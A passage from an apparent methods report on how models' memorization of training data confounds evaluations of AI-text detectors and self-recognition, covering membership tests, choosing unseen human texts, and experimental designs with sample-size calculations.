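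Shi and colleagues tested 15 unsupervised methods, which need no labeled examples, and three supervised ones, which learn from texts labeled as seen or unseen. The unsupervised methods averaged an AUROC of 0.58. The best of them was Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, at 0.68. Guided completion, which names the dataset in the prompt, scored 0.49. The best supervised method also reached 0.68, but it fell to 0.61 when its labeled examples came from other kinds of text.

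The table gives averages over four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The last two columns show the true positive rate, the share of seen texts a method identifies, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts. Guessing would identify 5% of the seen texts.

| Kind of text | Zlib, AUROC | Zlib, seen texts identified | Best unsupervised method, seen texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
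| Web pages | 0.64 | 12% | 24% |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 7% | 39% |
| Web pages about math | 0.59 | 10% | 12% |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.65 | 14% | 17% |
| GSM8K, a set of math problems | 0.91 | 68% | 68% |

The 39% for academic papers comes from a method with an overall AUROC of only 0.57, so a tester would have had little reason to choose that method.

Sets of purpose-written math problems were by far the easiest to detect. Methods that worked reasonably well overall had an average AUROC of 0.86 on these sets and 0.59 on everything else. Web pages about math were hard to detect, so the topic can't be the reason. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since those web pages appeared nine times each in the training data and were still harder to detect than a set of math problems that appeared 1.5 times on average. A membership test that works on a math benchmark may therefore fail on news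 articles.

ReCaLL's results were also reversed on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.10. The method assumes that an unfamiliar prefix disturbs the model's memory of texts it has seen. Shi and colleagues explain that GSM8K problems have such a rigid format that the prefix served as an example and made the seen problems easier to predict.

To find out how much the matching matters, they also drew the seen texts at random, controlling only the number of texts and tokens. The seen web pages about math then dated from 2011 on average, and the unseen ones from 2019. On these pages, the AUROC of the loss rose from 0.53 to about 0.82, while Zlib's fell from 0.59 to about 0.28 and another method's rose by 0.42. A difference between seen and unseen texts can therefore hide an effect of training or imitate one, and a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

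Even the 0.68 may be too high. The matching and the blind classifier both use only single words, so they could miss a shift in longer phrases caused by the overlap filter. Such a shift could partly explain why web pages were somewhat detectable here but not on Wang and colleagues' random split, though the models and their training data also differ.

### One news article or one Reddit comment

The results for web pages are the closest guide for news articles. Suppose a tester has 1,000 articles, half of them seen, and uses the best method in the table. It flags 120 seen articles (24% of 500) and 25 unseen ones (5% of 500), so 83% of its flags are correct. But it misses 380 seen articles, so an unflagged article has a 44% chance of having been seen. If only 100 of the 1,000 articles are seen, about two thirds of the flags are wrong, as with the hidden-word method.

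In practice, the tester would probably do worse. Shi and colleagues found the best method for web pages only by trying them all, and Zlib, the best method overall, identified half as many. The threshold is also uncertain, because 5% of the web-page test's 134 unseen texts is only about seven.

OLMo-Detect has no separate category for Reddit comments. Its most similar texts are Stack Exchange posts, which average about 500 tokens, and the best method identified 17% of them. Most Reddit comments are much shorter, so a test has less text to use. In training, a comment may also have followed the rest of its thread, whereas the tester scores it alone. Meeus and colleagues point out that such missing context may weaken a loss test. A result for a single comment would therefore be very weak evidence. If the model's training data is public, searching it is far more reliable.

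### What contamination checks take for granted

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detecting contamination and identifies eight assumptions behind the methods. Six of the assumptions can fail, and the other two depend on such specific conditions that they are hard to evaluate.

| Assumption | When it can fail |
|---|---|
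| A seen text is more probable than an unseen one | The unseen texts are a more predictable kind of writing |
| A seen text is much more probable than a slightly altered copy | The altered copy contains rarer words |
| A seen text is much more probable under this model than under another | The other model has seen the text too |
| The model can recite a seen text | The model saw it only a few times |
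| The model's continuations of a seen text vary little | The task allows few different answers, as in multiple choice |
| The model can reproduce examples from a dataset when given its name | The training data didn't keep the examples together with the name |
| The model can fill in key details of a seen text, such as names | Not verified |
| The model does much better on seen questions than on altered versions | Not verified |

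They tested three of these assumptions themselves, those about probability, recitation and variation. Methods based on these assumptions were close to guessing on pretraining data. On one fine-tuning dataset, however, the loss had an AUROC of 0.994, so how well a method works can depend on the stage of training.

Fu and colleagues also took the seen and unseen texts from different kinds of writing. The AUROC was high when the seen texts were the more predictable kind and low when they were the less predictable kind, so it depended mainly on the kind of writing, not on what the model had seen. An audit that compared the BBC's summaries with unseen forum posts would have the same problem.

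### A procedure for testers

1. **Try the membership test on texts of known status.** Use an open model whose published data settles which texts it saw, and the same kind of text as in the audit. If the test fails there, it gives no useful evidence about a closed model. Texts inserted into the training data on purpose are another option, but they may not behave like ordinary writing. Meeus and colleagues used invented passages that the developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, had added to its training data. The loss had an AUROC of only 0.51 for passages that appeared 10 times and 0.59 for those that appeared 1,000 times.

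2. **Match the seen and unseen sets.** They should have the same source, period, format and length, and similar word frequencies. The seen texts should also be word-for-word the versions in the training data. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in each of a number of seen texts. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unseen texts, the loss test flagged none of the edited ones.

3. **Run a blind baseline.** Train a word-count classifier on 80% of the texts, test it on the rest, and repeat this until every text has been in the test portion once. Keep texts by the same author together, or the classifier may learn the names of characters. Das and colleagues found that this precaution lowered the AUROC on a benchmark of books from 0.91 to 0.80. If the result is clearly above 0.5, look at the most useful words and repair the sets. With 100 texts in each set, the margin of error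 is about 0.08, so a small test can easily miss a shift. A score near 0.5 doesn't rule one out either, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

4. **Report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.** Choose the threshold on unseen texts that play no part in the final result, and state how many there were. With only 100 unseen texts, a false positive rate of 1% depends on a single text.

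5. **Never use machine-written text as the unseen set.** As Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment showed, a membership test may mistake it for training data. A blind baseline will usually reveal the difference between the sets, but no adjustment of the threshold can remove it.

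## Choosing human texts the model cannot have seen

Membership tests rarely settle whether a model saw an ordinary news article, but a tester can sometimes avoid the question by choosing texts that can't have been in the training data. New public texts are the easiest of these to find, but their authorship is the least certain.

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Public writing from before that date is almost certainly human, but it is probably in a model's training data. Writing published after the training data ends avoids that problem but may be AI-written. If a model's training data runs past November 2022, no public text can be assumed to be both human-written and absent from the training data.

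Models with early training cutoffs leave a gap between the cutoff and ChatGPT's release. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses ChronoGPT, a family of small language models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by the end of its year. The 2019 version was trained on nothing from the almost three years before ChatGPT, so public texts from those years are both new to it and almost certainly human. This helps when testing a likelihood-based detector, because the tester can choose the scoring model, but not when testing whether Claude Opus 5.5 can detect AI text or recognize its own.

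### Four sources of human texts

| Source | Is it human? | Is it unseen? | Cost | Is it typical of what people write now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text from before ChatGPT | almost certainly, after inspection | probably not | very low | many genres, but older topics and style |
| Public text from after the model's release | uncertain | yes, unless it repeats older text | low, but each new model needs new texts | yes |
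| Private archive from before ChatGPT | almost certainly | very probably | permissions and privacy rules | often only one kind of writer |
| Newly commissioned writing | yes, if someone supervises the writers | yes, until someone publishes it | high | only if the task resembles ordinary writing |

A private archive from before ChatGPT is the best choice where one exists. Desai and colleagues had access to 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews were never public, and neither was who wrote each one. The researchers used them to test whether models can name a text's author, but the reviews would suit a detection test equally well. However, hardly anyone can repeat the work. A university ethics board had to approve it, and one coauthor, who had helped run the conference, did all the experiments alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

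A private collection can include texts that are also public. Six researchers contributed 398 other reviews from their own files, and 19 of these were also on a public website, without the reviewer's name. The collection runs from 2015 to 2026, so for the later reviews we also rely on the reviewers' word that they wrote them themselves.

Old printed texts that nobody has digitized, such as the forgotten books a blogger scanned to test Pangram, have similar advantages, but their style is dated.

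Commissioned writing can be both human and unseen by the model, but writers may use a chatbot, so the tester has to watch them work or record their drafts. The assignment can also make the texts less natural. In TwiceTold, one of the datasets in Desai and colleagues' corpus, people write stories in their own words from a model's ideas. This helps separate ideas from prose, but most fiction isn't written this way.

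### Old public text needs inspection too

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, the study of detectors on Kazakh text, shows how to establish that a text predates ChatGPT. Its encyclopedia articles come from a copy of Kazakh Wikipedia dated May 1, 2022. Its news and student essays come from pages that Common Crawl captured before ChatGPT's release, and its other web text from snapshots taken in 2018. A saved copy is better evidence than the date printed on a page, because editors can rewrite an article without changing its date.

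Proof of age doesn't guarantee that a passage is usable. The study's author, a native speaker, read a first sample, removed faulty passages and added filters for the problems that turned up. The author then read a fresh sample of 52 human passages, 13 from each of four kinds of text, and judged 33 valid. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were boilerplate or partly in Russian. Student reports and essays were the worst, with 6 valid passages out of 13. These are one person's judgments, and the sample is small. After weighting by the size of each kind of text, the author estimated that 66% of the human passages are valid, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

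Machine translation is the most serious of these defects for a detection test. A machine-translated passage can be ten years old and still not be ordinary human writing, so a detector that flags it isn't clearly wrong. However, bad passages don't explain the high false positive rates in this study. Two public detectors flagged 27% and 85% of the 33 valid passages (9 and 28 passages), close to their rates on all the human test passages (25.5% and 81.4%).

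Desai and colleagues found similar problems in their much larger corpus, including machine-translated spam and pre-2022 web snippets with AI-written summaries added later. They excluded 2,002 of their 11,689 human documents from the false positive rates, including everything not in English. A tester who skips this step may count a correct detection of AI text as a false positive. Reading 50 random passages takes perhaps an hour, and the share that are valid belongs in the report.

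### Why the release date is safer than the stated cutoff

A developer's stated cutoff generally applies only to pretraining. Desai and colleagues point out that post-training can use newer text, so only texts from after the release are completely safe. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026, but Anthropic did not release it until November 9, so a story from September could have been part of its post-training.

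The training data from a particular source can also end well before the stated cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo 2's main pretraining data for 14-word passages from the statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021, and from none released in 2023 or later. The last document they found is from November 2, 2022, a year before the cutoff in the model's documentation. A tester who assumed the model had seen everything before the stated cutoff would have mislabeled a year of these documents.

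The human texts need to be newer than the latest release among all the models in the test, including any trained detector, which its developer may have retrained recently. Desai and colleagues collected public texts from after September 22, 2026, the release date of Opus 5.5, but 8% of those texts are older than GPT-6.1 Sol, 23% are older than Gemini 4 Argon and 28% are older than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

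Some or all of a text may also be older than its publication date. A newly published short story may have appeared on the author's blog years ago, and a news article may quote an old speech at length. Searching the web for a few distinctive sentences will catch the obvious cases.

Even a text that passes all these checks is new to the model only in its wording. The model may still have trained on the same genre or on other work by the same writer, and Desai and colleagues show that it can often name the author of a brand-new text.

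### How much new text is AI-written?

The share of AI-written text depends heavily on the genre. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on their recent texts, and it labeled 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews and 30 of 120 papers on language processing as AI-written. It also labeled 188 of 1,000 US news articles and op-eds in a separate set, but a negligible number of Reddit comments and short stories. If Pangram is roughly right, new fiction is a much safer source of human text than new peer reviews.

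Removing the texts that a detector flags and treating the rest as human makes the set cleaner, but it also discards the human texts that the detector wrongly flags. The same detector will then have a false positive rate of zero on the remaining texts by construction. Other detectors that make similar mistakes will also look better than they are.

### From old benchmarks to new stories

Desai and colleagues' main results come from old and new public benchmarks, most of which may have been in the models' training data. Of the 36,427 documents, 11,689 are fully human, 16,149 are fully AI-written, 8,539 have a person's ideas in AI prose, and 50 have a model's ideas in human prose. Accuracy is averaged over these four kinds of text, so the 50 documents with a model's ideas in human prose count as much as the 16,149 fully AI-written ones.

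On these documents, the best prompted detectors matched the trained ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon classified the prose correctly 98% to 99% of the time, and Pangram did so 98% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of text on which Pangram can be scored fairly. The average excludes texts with human ideas in AI prose, because the benchmarks count even lightly polished texts as AI prose and Pangram doesn't. The three models scored 89% to 90% on identifying who had the ideas, and IdeaLens, a detector trained for that task, scored 87%.

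If these scores depended on the models having seen the texts, they should fall on new ones. The researchers therefore tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories from after both models' training cutoffs.

| Model and question | New stories | Fiction in the full corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, prose | 98.7% | 99.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prose | 96.5% | 98.1% | −1.6 |
| Opus 5.5, ideas | 89.7% | 89.2% | +0.6 |
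| GPT-6.1 Sol, ideas | 87.1% | 90.5% | −3.4 |

The largest drop was 3.4 points, in Sol's judgments about ideas. Neither model lost more than 1.6 points on prose, which is what most detection tests measure. Memory of the texts is therefore very unlikely to account for most of the accuracy on fiction.

The check is much weaker as evidence about false positives. Only 50 of the 200 stories are fully human, and they appeared in 20 venues between October 1 and 16, after both models' releases. Another 50 are the TwiceTold stories, with AI ideas in human prose, and models wrote the prose of the remaining 100. Because the average gives each kind of story equal weight, an effect limited to the fully human stories changes the average by only a quarter of its size. Sol's drop of 1.6 points on prose could therefore be a drop of 6.4 points on those stories, or about three more errors among 50.

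The TwiceTold stories may not test anything new either. The full corpus also has exactly 50 documents with AI ideas in human prose, all from TwiceTold, so both sides of the comparison appear to use the same stories. If so, a quarter of the average could not have changed.

### 812 articles that Pangram calls human

The news articles, published on November 10 and 11, 2026, give a larger sample. Desai and colleagues treated the 812 that Pangram labeled human as human-written. The table compares the share of these that each model called AI-written with its false positive rate on the 9,687 older English texts.

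| Model | Older human texts | New articles that Pangram calls human |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% |

For Carbon, this means one flagged document among the older texts and about four among the new articles. The difference in rates is too large to be due to chance, but it has at least two plausible causes.

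One possible explanation is that the models have lost an advantage. If Carbon's training data included many of the older texts, or if it could at least detect that they predated ChatGPT, it could label them human on that basis. With a new article, it has to judge the writing itself, and it makes more mistakes.

The other possibility is that some of the 812 articles are AI-written and Pangram missed them. Pangram caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written texts on the benchmarks. If it did as well on the news and its 188 flags were all correct, it missed about six AI-written articles. Carbon flagged only four, so all four may be AI-written.

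This explanation is harder to believe for the other models. Opus 5.5 flagged about 28 of the 812 articles, and those flags could all be correct only if Pangram missed at least 13% of the AI-written articles. That is conceivable, since Pangram missed 10% in Epoch AI's test with imitations of particular authors. DeepSeek flagged about 167, which would require Pangram to have missed nearly half. Most of DeepSeek's flags are surely errors, but not necessarily because the articles are unfamiliar to it. The older set also mixes essays, fiction, reviews and other genres, so news may just be harder for DeepSeek.

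We can't use Pangram's labels to choose between these explanations because Pangram is itself one of the detectors whose accuracy on new text is in doubt. When Carbon and Pangram disagree about an article, we can't tell from the label which one is wrong. We also miss the mistakes they share. If both misclassify a stiffly written human article as AI, it ends up among the 188 and counts as a success for Carbon. The 0.5% could therefore be too high or too low.

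The detectors disagree more about the articles Pangram labeled AI. Carbon labeled about 41 of those 188 articles human. Either Carbon misses far more AI text in current news than on the benchmarks, or Pangram has mislabeled a number of articles by human journalists. A third detector wouldn't settle this, since detectors can make the same mistakes. Settling it would take evidence from outside the text, such as drafts or an editing history.

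### Changing the years

A model can also recognize that a text is old without having seen it. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited dates in a text as evidence, but when Desai and colleagues replaced every year with 2026, its verdicts and those of the other strong models hardly changed. DeepSeek's accuracy on ideas, however, fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

So the stronger models don't depend on the years, even though they mention them, but the experiment leaves other signs of age in place. An article about a new phone with a physical keyboard still sounds old when its year is changed to 2026. A model that has memorized an article will also still recognize it with a few digits changed. The result rules out one shortcut, but it isn't evidence that the texts were unfamiliar.

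### New posts from Reddit

*RepreGuard* uses new human texts to check a different kind of detector. The detector runs a text through Llama 3.1 8B and records the model's internal activations. From a small set of paired human and AI texts, it learns the direction in which the two groups' activations differ most, and it classifies a text as AI-written if its activations lie far enough along that direction. The human texts in the main benchmark are arXiv papers, BBC news, stories from a writing forum and Yelp reviews, all public and old enough to be in Llama's training data, so the direction could partly reflect whether Llama was trained on a text.

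If the detector relied mainly on familiarity, it should label most unseen human texts as AI-written. It was right 95.8% of the time on average on 2,000 Reddit posts from 2025, so heavy reliance on familiarity is unlikely. A smaller effect is still possible, and checking for one requires comparing the 4.2% error rate (about 84 posts) with the same detector's error rate on older Reddit posts.

Nobody can be sure people wrote all 2,000 posts, which weakens the check. Suppose 60 of them are AI-written and the detector catches 48. Then 48 of its 84 apparent false positives are correct detections, and its real false positive rate is 36 out of 1,940, or 1.9%. The 12 AI posts it missed would be counted as correctly identified human texts. Both distortions would grow in a forum with more AI writing.

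### What a drop at the cutoff does and doesn't show

Many researchers compare a model's results on texts from before and after its training cutoff, and treat a drop on the later texts as a sign of memorization. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that the same source can produce a drop or not, depending on how the tester uses it.

The researchers used a language model, o4-mini, to turn theorems from math and physics papers posted to arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025 into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. Eight models with training cutoffs within that period were on average 2.2 points more accurate on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers. The researchers then hid five terms in each paper's abstract and asked models to fill them in. Accuracy on this task usually fell after the cutoff. It fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for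 three models on papers from an earlier benchmark, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others on 400 of the newer papers. The smaller drops could be chance, since those 400 papers provided only about 2,000 blanks.

The likely explanation is that memory of the papers helps a model restore their exact wording but not solve a new problem based on them. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which models are known to score clearly lower when the problems were published after the training cutoff. The drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems.

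The model may therefore have seen the source even if the results don't drop at the cutoff. In a detection test, the human texts normally keep their original wording, as the abstracts with hidden terms do, so memorization can affect the results. If the test uses AI rewrites of old human texts, the results may show no change at the cutoff even if the model knows every original.

A drop doesn't prove memorization either. Newer abstracts may contain newer terms, which are harder for a model to guess if they weren't in its training data. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how far such differences between periods can mislead. They gave models a quarter of a year, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. The ChronoGPT version trained only on data through 2011 still had an AUROC of 0.60 on later quarters, apparently because its general associations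 with dates happened to fit. Over all 100 quarters, it scored 0.64. If a newer model scored 0.64, comparing that with the chance level of 0.5 would suggest weak memorization.

Seven newer models answered the same questions as ChronoGPT versions that couldn't know the outcome. The ChronoGPT versions together scored 0.48 and the newer models between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of the seven were still clearly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence of memory, and it doesn't assume that an uninformed model scores 0.5.

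Changes in language between periods can also have the opposite effect to memorization. The Federal Reserve's language has changed so much over the decades that documents from after a ChronoGPT version's cutoff were usually more predictable to it than those from before. A likelihood-based detector built on these models would therefore flag the unseen documents as AI-written more often, whereas memorization should make it flag the seen ones more often. A tester can check for such language differences by scoring both sets with a model older than either, because any difference in its scores can't come from memory of the texts.

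A test that finds no drop may also have been too small to detect one. Arunkumar and colleagues checked whether models whose training data could have included later outcomes made better forecasts of economic growth when they read the Federal Reserve's documents. The largest improvement was 3.4%, but with the data available, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% or more. The researchers recommend reporting that limit along with the result.

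By the same calculation, a tester needs about 770 human texts on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. With only 50 new texts, a detector whose true rate is 3% will make no errors in about one test out of five.

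## Comparing seen and unseen texts in one experiment

Testing a model only on texts it can't have seen avoids the effect of familiarity but doesn't show how large that effect is. Anyone judging an older test built on public texts needs that information to know how far to trust its published score. A tester can measure the effect by including both seen and unseen human texts in the same experiment.

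### Three groups of texts

The basic design has three groups: human texts the model has seen, human texts it hasn't seen, and AI texts. They should match in genre, topic, length and format. The tester runs the same detector on all of them with the same threshold. Here is a possible result, with invented numbers:

| Group | Texts | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human, seen | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Human, unseen | 200 | 4 (2%) |
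| AI | 200 | 180 (90%) |

If the two human groups differ only in exposure, the gap of 6 percentage points estimates the effect of familiarity. Cooper and colleagues require the same kind of comparison for any claim that a model has memorized a text.

The AI texts show whether the detector works at all, since a detector that never labels a text "AI" would show no gap between seen and unseen human texts either. They can also reveal that the two human groups are poorly matched. Suppose a model writes half of the AI texts on the topics of the seen human texts and half on the topics of the unseen ones. The detector's scoring model has seen neither half, so if the detector catches 95% of one half and 85% of the other, the topics probably differ in difficulty, and that difference may also explain part of the gap between the human groups.

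The number of texts needed in each human group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of seen and unseen human texts that the detector flags. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means that four out of five such experiments would detect the gap. For 8% and 2%, the formula gives

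n = 7.84 · (0.0736 + 0.0196) / 0.0036 ≈ 203

so about 200 texts per group are enough. An exact test, which is safer when the detector flags only four texts in a group, needs about 240. Smaller effects are much more expensive. A gap between 5% and 2% takes nearly 600 texts per group.

Detecting a gap is also easier than measuring it precisely. With 200 texts per group, the 6-point estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true effect could be from 2 to 10 points.

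### The same design for self-recognition

Suppose a model has to pick its own summary from a pair in which a person wrote the other. It is right in 80% of pairs when it has seen the human summary in training and in 62% when it hasn't. These numbers are also invented. The formula gives 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.2356) / 0.0324, or about 96 pairs per group.

The model beats guessing by 30 points on the seen texts and by 12 on the unseen ones, so familiarity would account for 18 of the 30 points. The remaining 12 points are more interesting, but 96 pairs are too few to study them. A test needs about 130 unseen pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model with a true accuracy of 62% does better than guessing. Even with enough pairs, the model might only be distinguishing AI writing from human writing. The tester can check this by adding summaries by other AI models.

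A gap near zero is harder to interpret in a self-knowledge test than in a detection test, because familiarity can make a model reject some human summaries and claim others as its own, and these effects would partly cancel. Looking at the individual texts can help. If the model rejects the famous ones with unusual confidence and claims the merely predictable ones, familiarity matters even though the gap is small.

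### One set of texts, two versions of a model

Even carefully matched sets of texts may differ in ways that nobody thought to check. Testing two versions of a model on the same texts avoids this problem. Suppose the older version's training data ends in 2019 and the newer version's ends in 2021. A public article from 2020 is then unseen for the older version and probably seen for the newer one. If only the newer version flags the article, its wording alone can't explain the result.

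But newer versions usually differ in more than their training data. In tests by Desai and colleagues, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 16 months later. General improvement of this size could easily hide an effect of familiarity or pass for one. The tester therefore needs control texts that both versions have seen, such as articles from 2015. In this invented example, the scoring model of a likelihood-based detector changes from the older version to the newer one:

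| Human texts | Flagged with older version | Flagged with newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2020, seen only by the newer version | 2% | 9% | +7 |
| From 2015, seen by both | 8% | 9% | +1 |

The control texts suggest that the newer version would have flagged one point more anyway, which leaves 7 − 1 = 6 points attributable to familiarity. The two versions also need separate thresholds, because a better model predicts nearly all text more accurately. One solution is to set each threshold so that the detector catches 90% of the texts in the same AI-written set.

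Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure memorization in Pythia, with the copies of each model that EleutherAI had saved during training as the versions. For a group of texts g and a control group, they calculate

effect = (Y_after(g) − Y_before(g)) − (Y_after(control) − Y_before(control))

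where Y is the average log-probability of the texts, before and after the model trains on g. Comparing seen and unseen texts directly requires that the two groups would have scored the same without the training. Difference-in-differences requires only that their scores would have changed by the same amount, an assumption known as parallel trends. Two groups of unequal difficulty can meet this condition.

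Lesci and colleagues used texts the model never trained on as their control. A tester can use both kinds of control, because each has a different weakness. The newer version may have trained on more copies of the 2015 articles, which would make the estimate too low. Texts that neither version has seen avoid this problem, but they usually have to be newer than both cutoffs, so their topics differ. If the two controls give clearly different estimates, at least one violates the parallel-trends assumption.

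With either control, the difference still reflects both memory of the text and familiarity with the events of 2020, because the newer version was trained on many other pages about that year. Unpublished writing from 2020 would separate the two effects, since the newer version's training data covers the events but not the wording.

*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* compared GPT-2 Large with Qwen-2-0.5B-Instruct, but did not include human texts that both models had seen as a control. The AUROC was about 2.4 points lower with Qwen, the newer model, and nobody can tell how much of that drop comes from familiarity with the texts.

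Even a careful comparison of versions is uninformative if it uses too few texts. Arunkumar and colleagues compared consecutive versions of ChronoGPT on economic outcomes that became public between the two cutoffs. Each comparison had only 16 to 20 outcomes, and the confidence intervals for the difference in AUROC were between 0.61 and 1.08 wide, so the results couldn't show whether the newer version remembered anything. Detection tests need far more texts. Suppose that in the invented example, 8% of the 2020 articles change to "AI" with the newer version and 1% change back, while 4% of the 2015 articles change to "AI" and 3% change back. The net change is 7 points for the 2020 articles and 1 point for the 2015 articles, and detecting the 6-point difference takes about 340 articles per group. This is more than the simple design needs, because the 2015 control articles add random error.

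The effect may also be small because models forget. Lesci and colleagues found that all groups of texts became more probable right after the model trained on them, but for many groups the effect was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. More of the effect remained for texts seen late in training and in larger models. Two articles that each appeared once in the training data may therefore show effects of different sizes.

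### Inserting texts at random

In the strongest design, the tester randomly chooses which texts a model trains on. The seen and unseen texts are then alike on average in every other respect, including those the tester hasn't thought of. The tester can also set how often each text appears in training.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, compared seen and unseen texts using CroissantLLM, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The idea comes from mapmakers, who added fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. The researchers had Llama 2 7B generate passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each into a different, randomly chosen public-domain book 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. CroissantLLM was trained on these books twice, so it saw each passage twice as many times as it was inserted. For comparison, they generated more passages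 in the same way and left them out of the training data.

The table shows how well a membership test separated the inserted passages from the excluded ones. The test divides a passage's loss under CroissantLLM by its loss under Llama 2 7B. Each AUROC comes from 500 passages of each kind, which gives a margin of error of nearly 0.04.

| Length of passage | 1 insertion | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
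| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A 50-token passage was practically undetectable after being inserted 100 times. The researchers thought the model might be ignoring the passages because they were unrelated to the surrounding book, so they also repeated real 50-token excerpts from the books 100 times. The AUROC for these excerpts was 0.492, no better than guessing.

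The study also shows why random assignment matters. Among the 100-token passages inserted 1,000 times, the more surprising ones were easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.8 for the most surprising and 0.65 for the least. In the Pile, however, the most frequently repeated passages tend to be more predictable, so a researcher who only observes which passages a model remembers can't easily separate the effect of repetition from that of wording.

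In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale. They assigned book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and trained a twin of each model without the inserted texts. Researchers can therefore score the same passage with a model that was trained on it and an otherwise nearly identical one that wasn't.

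Neither study measured AI text detection or self-recognition. Five searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that randomly assigns which texts a model sees in training and then measures either one. The closest is *Memory Dial* (2026), which repeatedly trains models on 50 chosen examples from each benchmark and withholds others, but it measures how well the models answer the benchmark questions. With 50 texts per group, a detection test could reliably find only a very large effect, such as a rise in false positives from 2% to about 18%.

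The Hubble results allow a rough estimate for the simplest detector, one that flags texts with low perplexity. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from little-known books into the training data and reported, as an AUROC, how well the loss separates them from passages with no copies there. The last column gives an estimate, based on each AUROC, of the share of seen passages a detector would flag if its threshold flagged 2% of the unseen ones. The estimate assumes that the losses of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

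| Copies in the training data | AUROC of the loss, 8-billion-parameter model, 500 billion tokens | Estimated share of seen passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.556 | 3% |
| 16 | 0.732 | 12% |
| 64 | 0.996 | 95% |

By this estimate, the invented 8% would correspond to between 4 and 16 copies. One copy would have little effect, which fits the conclusion of *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that memorization takes substantial repetition. That paper adds that text that seems memorized after a single exposure often turns out to be a template or a frequent pattern. The estimate depends on the far ends of the two curves, where the normal assumption is least reliable, so the percentages are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

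The same number of copies can also have different effects in different models. After 1,000 insertions, the plain loss had an AUROC of only 0.611 for CroissantLLM's longest passages, while the AUROC for Hubble's largest model was 0.996 with 64 copies. CroissantLLM is smaller, and its training data is six times as large. Wei and colleagues found that models memorize a text less when the same number of copies is spread over more training data. In another experiment, they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, and the finished model had not retained them. A count from a corpus search therefore can't be converted directly into an expected number of false positives.

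The Hubble models and the list of inserted texts are public, so anyone could run the detection experiment that hasn't been done. A tester would use the model trained on the inserted texts as the scoring model and measure the share of passages the detector flags at each number of copies. With the twin, which was trained without those texts, the share should be the same for every number of copies. Self-recognition would be harder to test because the Hubble models have had no chat training, and the failure of Llama 3's base model suggests that they couldn't answer a question about their own writing. A tester could instead train a classifier on their activations, or first give both models the same chat training.

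### Sorting texts by an uncertain score

When a tester can't establish which texts a model has seen, sorting them with a membership test makes the effect of familiarity look much smaller than it is. If the tester labels the half with the higher scores "seen" and the other half "unseen", many texts end up in the wrong half, which shrinks the difference in how the detector treats the two halves.

The best membership tests on OLMo-Detect, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.68. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow normal curves with equal spread, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

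d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.68) ≈ 0.66

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With as many seen texts as unseen ones, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, and the share of correct labels is Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.33), or about 63%.

Suppose the detector flags 8% of seen texts and 2% of unseen ones. The group labeled "seen" is 63% seen and 37% unseen, so the detector flags 0.63 · 8 + 0.37 · 2 = 5.8% of it. The group labeled "unseen" has the reverse mix, so the detector flags 0.37 · 8 + 0.63 · 2 = 4.2% of it. The gap shrinks from 6 points to about 1.6, and detecting it takes roughly 3,100 texts per group instead of 200. In the self-recognition example, the gap would shrink from 18 points to less than 5.

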